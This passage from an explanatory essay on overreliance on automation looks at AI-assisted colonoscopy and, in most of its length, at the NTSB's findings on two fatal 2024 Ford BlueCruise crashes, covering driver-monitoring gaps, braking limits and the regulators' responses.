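Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing doctors recorded colonoscopies before and after months of using AI and asking them to search as carefully as they can. If the problem is habit, most of the deficit should disappear in this test. If doctors still miss adenomas they would once have recognised, they have lost skill. A comparison group that did not use AI over the same months would show how much of the change came from workload or the passage of time.

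Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of operators applies to trainees, but the study provides little evidence about them because every doctor in it had learned to find adenomas without AI. A doctor who trains with the boxes on the screen from the first day may never learn to find adenomas unaided, and comparing detection before and after AI was introduced would not reveal the problem.

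## Cars that steer themselves under supervision, 2016–2026

A driver may have only a few seconds to check an automated system, whereas a doctor can usually take a minute to check a program's diagnosis. With *partial driving automation*, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over if the system misses something. The view through the windscreen is independent evidence, since a stopped car is visible whether or not the system has detected it. People who steer by hand have to look at the road to stay in their lane, but with the system on, the car will usually stay in its lane even if they look away.

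The first fatal crash with such a system that the NTSB investigated happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path. Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by measuring the turning force of hands on the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected this force for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB listed inattention due to overreliance among the causes of this crash and three later Tesla crashes, in Culver City and Mountain View, California, and Delray Beach, Florida. The Mountain View driver was playing a game on a phone. In March 2018, an Uber test car designed to drive itself, with an employee at the wheel as a backup, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the employee had been looking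 at a phone and that Uber had supervised its test drivers poorly.

After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to check drivers' attention than measuring force on the steering wheel, and to stop their systems from working on unsuitable roads. Ford, which did not make such a system then, released BlueCruise in 2021 with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, and limited hands-free driving to motorways it had mapped in detail. Despite these safeguards, cars using BlueCruise were involved in two fatal crashes in 2024.

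### Two crashes in eight days

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered away. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

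The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds the camera recorded this sequence:

- screen, 1.4 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- screen, 1.6 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- screen, 1 second
- road, 0.2 seconds

The driver looked at the road for one second in all, and the car travelled about 175 feet during his longest look at the screen. The motorway was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver ahead of him had quickly changed lanes to avoid it, by her estimate 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. Two weeks later he told Ford that he had "definitely" been paying attention to the road. He had kept looking up, so he may have believed this.

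At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Shortly before the Mach-E arrived, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis had swerved round the two stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers beyond them. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died; one was standing in the road and the other was getting out of a car. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered.

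The Ford's driver had been drinking. From a later hospital test, the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. The camera recorded her as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but a picture it took two seconds before the impact shows a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel.

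### Why the cars did not brake

BlueCruise uses adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, to slow for traffic. Ford designed the system so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Road signs and bridges can register as stopped vehicles, especially at long range, and a car that brakes hard for a bridge may cause a crash behind it.

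The Mach-E's separate emergency braking system had no such cut-off. It combined signals from a radar and a camera, and would brake only when its confidence reached 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia the system registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before the impact, at a distance of 49 feet and with a confidence of 0. The camera had detected no threat, so the signal probably came from the radar alone, which is poor at telling stopped vehicles from fixed objects. The system also requested a collision warning, which requires less confidence, but only in the last fifth of a second before the impact. In San Antonio the module that should have recorded these details saved no data about the crash.

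Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current automatic braking systems to react to a stationary vehicle when the car was travelling at high speed in the dark. Safety organisations had not tested the systems in those conditions. When Ford built these cars, American tests of automatic braking for a stopped car went up to 25 mph, and European tests went up to about 50 mph. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond the systems' capabilities, although it thought the system would have been more likely to help in Philadelphia if the Ford had been travelling at 45 mph.

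The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but did not mention that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph. It also described emergency braking as working up to the car's top speed, with a warning about poorer performance at night. Watching BlueCruise slow smoothly behind moving traffic, even a thousand times, would not teach a driver how it treats a stopped car, because that is a different task for the sensors. The system also gave no warning when it failed.

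Automatic braking should improve in future cars. A US safety standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires it to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and to brake to some extent at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the same point as a car that just manages to stop from 62 mph. In a study of US crash data that the NTSB cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

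### What the driver-monitoring camera measured

The camera sat on the steering column and tracked the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looked away from the road for five straight seconds, a message appeared, usually with a chime. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, the chime came three seconds after the message. If the driver still did not look back at the road, the alerts became more urgent, and eventually the car slowed to about 6 mph or stopped.

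The five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected a glance at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 530 feet between glances. The San Antonio driver looked up more often than that, and in his last five seconds the system rated him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

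Drivers can spot a hazard in such short glances only in favourable conditions. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues in which people detected obvious road hazards in video clips lasting less than half a second, but half of the clips contained a hazard. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe put hazards in only 1% of scenes, viewers missed 57% of the hazards. A stopped car on a nearly empty motorway at night is rarer still. It is also hard to recognise at a glance, because drivers can tell that a car ahead is stationary mainly by noticing that it is growing larger, which takes time.

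The camera failed differently in Philadelphia. Investigators put a driver in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The camera was below the phone, facing the driver, so it could not detect anything between the wheel and the windscreen. The system recorded that he was looking at the road whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

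In both cars the camera measured where the driver's eyes pointed, not whether the driver understood the scene. It was still an improvement on Tesla's earlier method, which measured force on the wheel, an even less direct sign of attention. But the Berlin control-room experiments had shown that people can open every reading they need and still miss what it means, and a driver can likewise look at the road without understanding what is happening on it. A driver may also see the danger and wait for the car to deal with it, as some drivers did in research by Victor and colleagues that the NTSB cites.

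Stricter monitoring is already possible. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which tests cars for buyers, gives its top ratings only to cars that alert the driver both when a single glance away lasts three seconds and when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The system must also detect a phone held near the top of the wheel.

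The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the European limit. But it is uncertain whether stricter alerts would have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford had already sounded two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, and its driver had gone back to the screen each time. The two-second reset might have helped more than an earlier chime, because two seconds of looking at the road would have given him time to notice that the Honda was not moving.

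Another approach is to let the driver do some of the steering. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, whom the NTSB also cites, found that drivers stay more engaged when the system lets them share the steering easily and holds the lane less precisely. The car drifts slightly, which reminds them that it needs watching. This works only if their hands are on the wheel, so it would mean giving up the hands-free driving that Ford sells by subscription.

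### How far overreliance explains the crashes

The NTSB named overreliance in the probable cause of both crashes, but the evidence is much stronger for San Antonio.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Police found no sign of it in the Ford's driver | About twice the legal standard or more |
| Speed | About 5 mph over the limit | About 27 mph over the limit |
| Distraction | Camera recorded looks at the navigation screen | Probable phone use, judged mainly from one picture |
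| Time the stopped car was in view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if the Genesis blocked the view |
| Gaze alerts in the last 30 seconds | Two | One |
| Driver's experience of BlueCruise | Had owned the car from new and driven over 11,000 miles | Unknown |

People also look at navigation screens when they steer by hand. Each of the San Antonio driver's last three looks was shorter than two seconds, the longest that federal guidelines recommend for using a device in a car, so those looks alone would be weak evidence of overreliance. The two alerts are stronger evidence, because each meant that he had looked away for at least five seconds without a break, which few people would risk at 75 mph if they had to steer. He knew the system well, and looking up would have taken almost no effort.

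His behaviour also fits a wider pattern. Several on-road studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers do more unrelated tasks, and look away from the road for longer, with partial automation on than when driving by hand. Part of the difference may arise because drivers choose to switch the system on when the road is easy or when they want to use a phone. Reagan and colleagues found that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with an older one from the same manufacturer. Wickens's comparison with a falling tree would predict this result.

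In the Philadelphia crash, alcohol alone could explain why the driver did not respond, without any overreliance on the system. Drunk drivers also hit stopped cars when steering by hand, and about 30% of US road deaths happen in crashes involving alcohol. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, an article about the findings, reports that the driver told a state trooper she might have passed out. The picture from two seconds before the impact shows her eyes open, which makes it less likely that she had passed out but does not show that she was alert.

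The NTSB inferred overreliance partly from the position of the driver's phone. It thought she was probably holding the phone at the top of the steering wheel to avoid alerts, but that is also a convenient place to hold a phone when the car is steering. Investigators could not interview her or examine the phone, and her call records show no conversation or text message at the time. She may well have been relying on the car too much, but the NTSB could have explained the crash without citing overreliance.

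BlueCruise may also have contributed by making it easy for a drunk driver to stay in her lane at 72 mph. Without it, she might have driven more slowly, or drifted out of her lane and crashed sooner, but it is impossible to tell which from one crash.

Speed more clearly contributed to the crash. At 45 mph, the Elantra would have been in view for nearly eight seconds instead of five. The Mach-E had a cruise control mode that adjusts to speed limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it, and the NTSB concluded that it was off. Even with it on, the driver could have set it to exceed the limit by 20 mph, allowing 65 mph through the roadworks. The NTSB listed this design among the contributing causes. Ford also let drivers switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise was steering, though neither of these drivers had done so.

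### Ford's reply and the regulators

After the NTSB's hearing on 31 March 2026, Ford pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", and promised to seriously consider the recommendations (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). It also noted that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers, according to CBT News. Ford had earlier told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, that its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse (Jacobs, *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*).

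Ford's statement is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because Ford designed the camera's timer to reset after a 0.2-second glance and the NTSB objected to that design. Driver inattention is also a poor defence for a system whose main known risk is making drivers inattentive. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* cites confidential documents from 2018 and 2019 showing that, while developing BlueCruise, Ford had seen some drivers stop watching the road or fail to respond to warnings. In one early trial, which used General Motors' competing system, 80% of participants missed important cues that the system had disengaged, Jacobs reports. Ford then changed its displays and messages, and it says it has found no sign of confusion among customers since the launch. Better displays can reduce mode confusion, but the San Antonio driver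 was not confused about what BlueCruise did.

The NTSB recommended that Ford make its driver-monitoring cameras add up short glances away from the road and detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. It also recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is steering and limit speeding more tightly. It asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, along with equipment that records what the system was doing before a crash and notifies the manufacturer. It asked the Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, to write design guidelines for these systems.

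In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked all three for replies within 90 days. It cannot make them act, and its earlier requests have had mixed results. It first asked for standard data recording in 2017. NHTSA planned a step towards such a rule in 2024 but dropped it in 2025. The NTSB was more satisfied with NHTSA's work on driver monitoring, where research has continued and some early results were presented in November 2025. The European Union has gone further. Since 2024 it has required new models to have systems that track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, and it extended the rule to all new cars in July 2026.

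NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise itself since April 2024. In January 2025 it began an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage covering 129,222 vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. Teslarati's *NHTSA dives deeper into Ford BlueCruise investigation* reports that one aim is to find out whether drivers can respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits. When NHTSA (2025) asked Ford for more information that June, it knew of four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall. Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles in December 2023 to add safeguards to its driver-assistance system, according to CBT News.

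### Whether these systems reduce crashes

Two fatal crashes cannot show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous, because investigators do not report on the trips it made safer. The best comparison the NTSB cites is a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. She compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, she found that the cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate. The institute concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

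Cicchino's baseline is useful because it isolates the effect of the extra automation. Good evidence shows that collision warnings and automatic braking reduce crashes, so a car that has them and also steers itself may look safe only because of the braking. But the study covered only two manufacturers' cars from 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise.

Such a study may also miss a real effect because it compares cars that have the system with cars that don't, regardless of how much drivers use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers use the system for a fifth of their miles and that it cuts crashes by 10% on those miles. If the risk per mile is otherwise the same, the car's overall crash rate falls by only 2%. A change that small would be very hard to detect, whether it was a decrease or an increase.

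Government crash reports are even less useful. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. Ford had filed 35, and nine other manufacturers had filed fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars may crash more often, or drivers may use its system more, but Tesla is also much better able to detect crashes because its cars automatically send it crash data, which prompted 83% of its reports.

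The data Ford collected automatically did not include whether the airbags had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. A manufacturer that learns of few crashes can report only those few, so its safety record looks better than it should.

Ford told The Wall Street Journal that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. That condition leaves out most of the problem, which is how safe the system is with the attention drivers actually give it. Ford's own evidence is mileage, most recently reported as 1 billion hands-free miles in Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (3 December 2026).

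A billion miles of driving is enough to calculate a meaningful crash rate, but only if every crash is counted and the comparison is fair. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on motorways with clear lane markings, where crashes per mile are relatively rare in any car. Drivers may also switch it off when traffic or weather becomes difficult, so that they steer the riskier miles themselves. A fair test would compare similar drivers in the same model of car, on the same roads and in the same conditions, with one group using the system and the other using only collision warnings and automatic braking. Manufacturers that record when their systems are on already have some of the data for this test.
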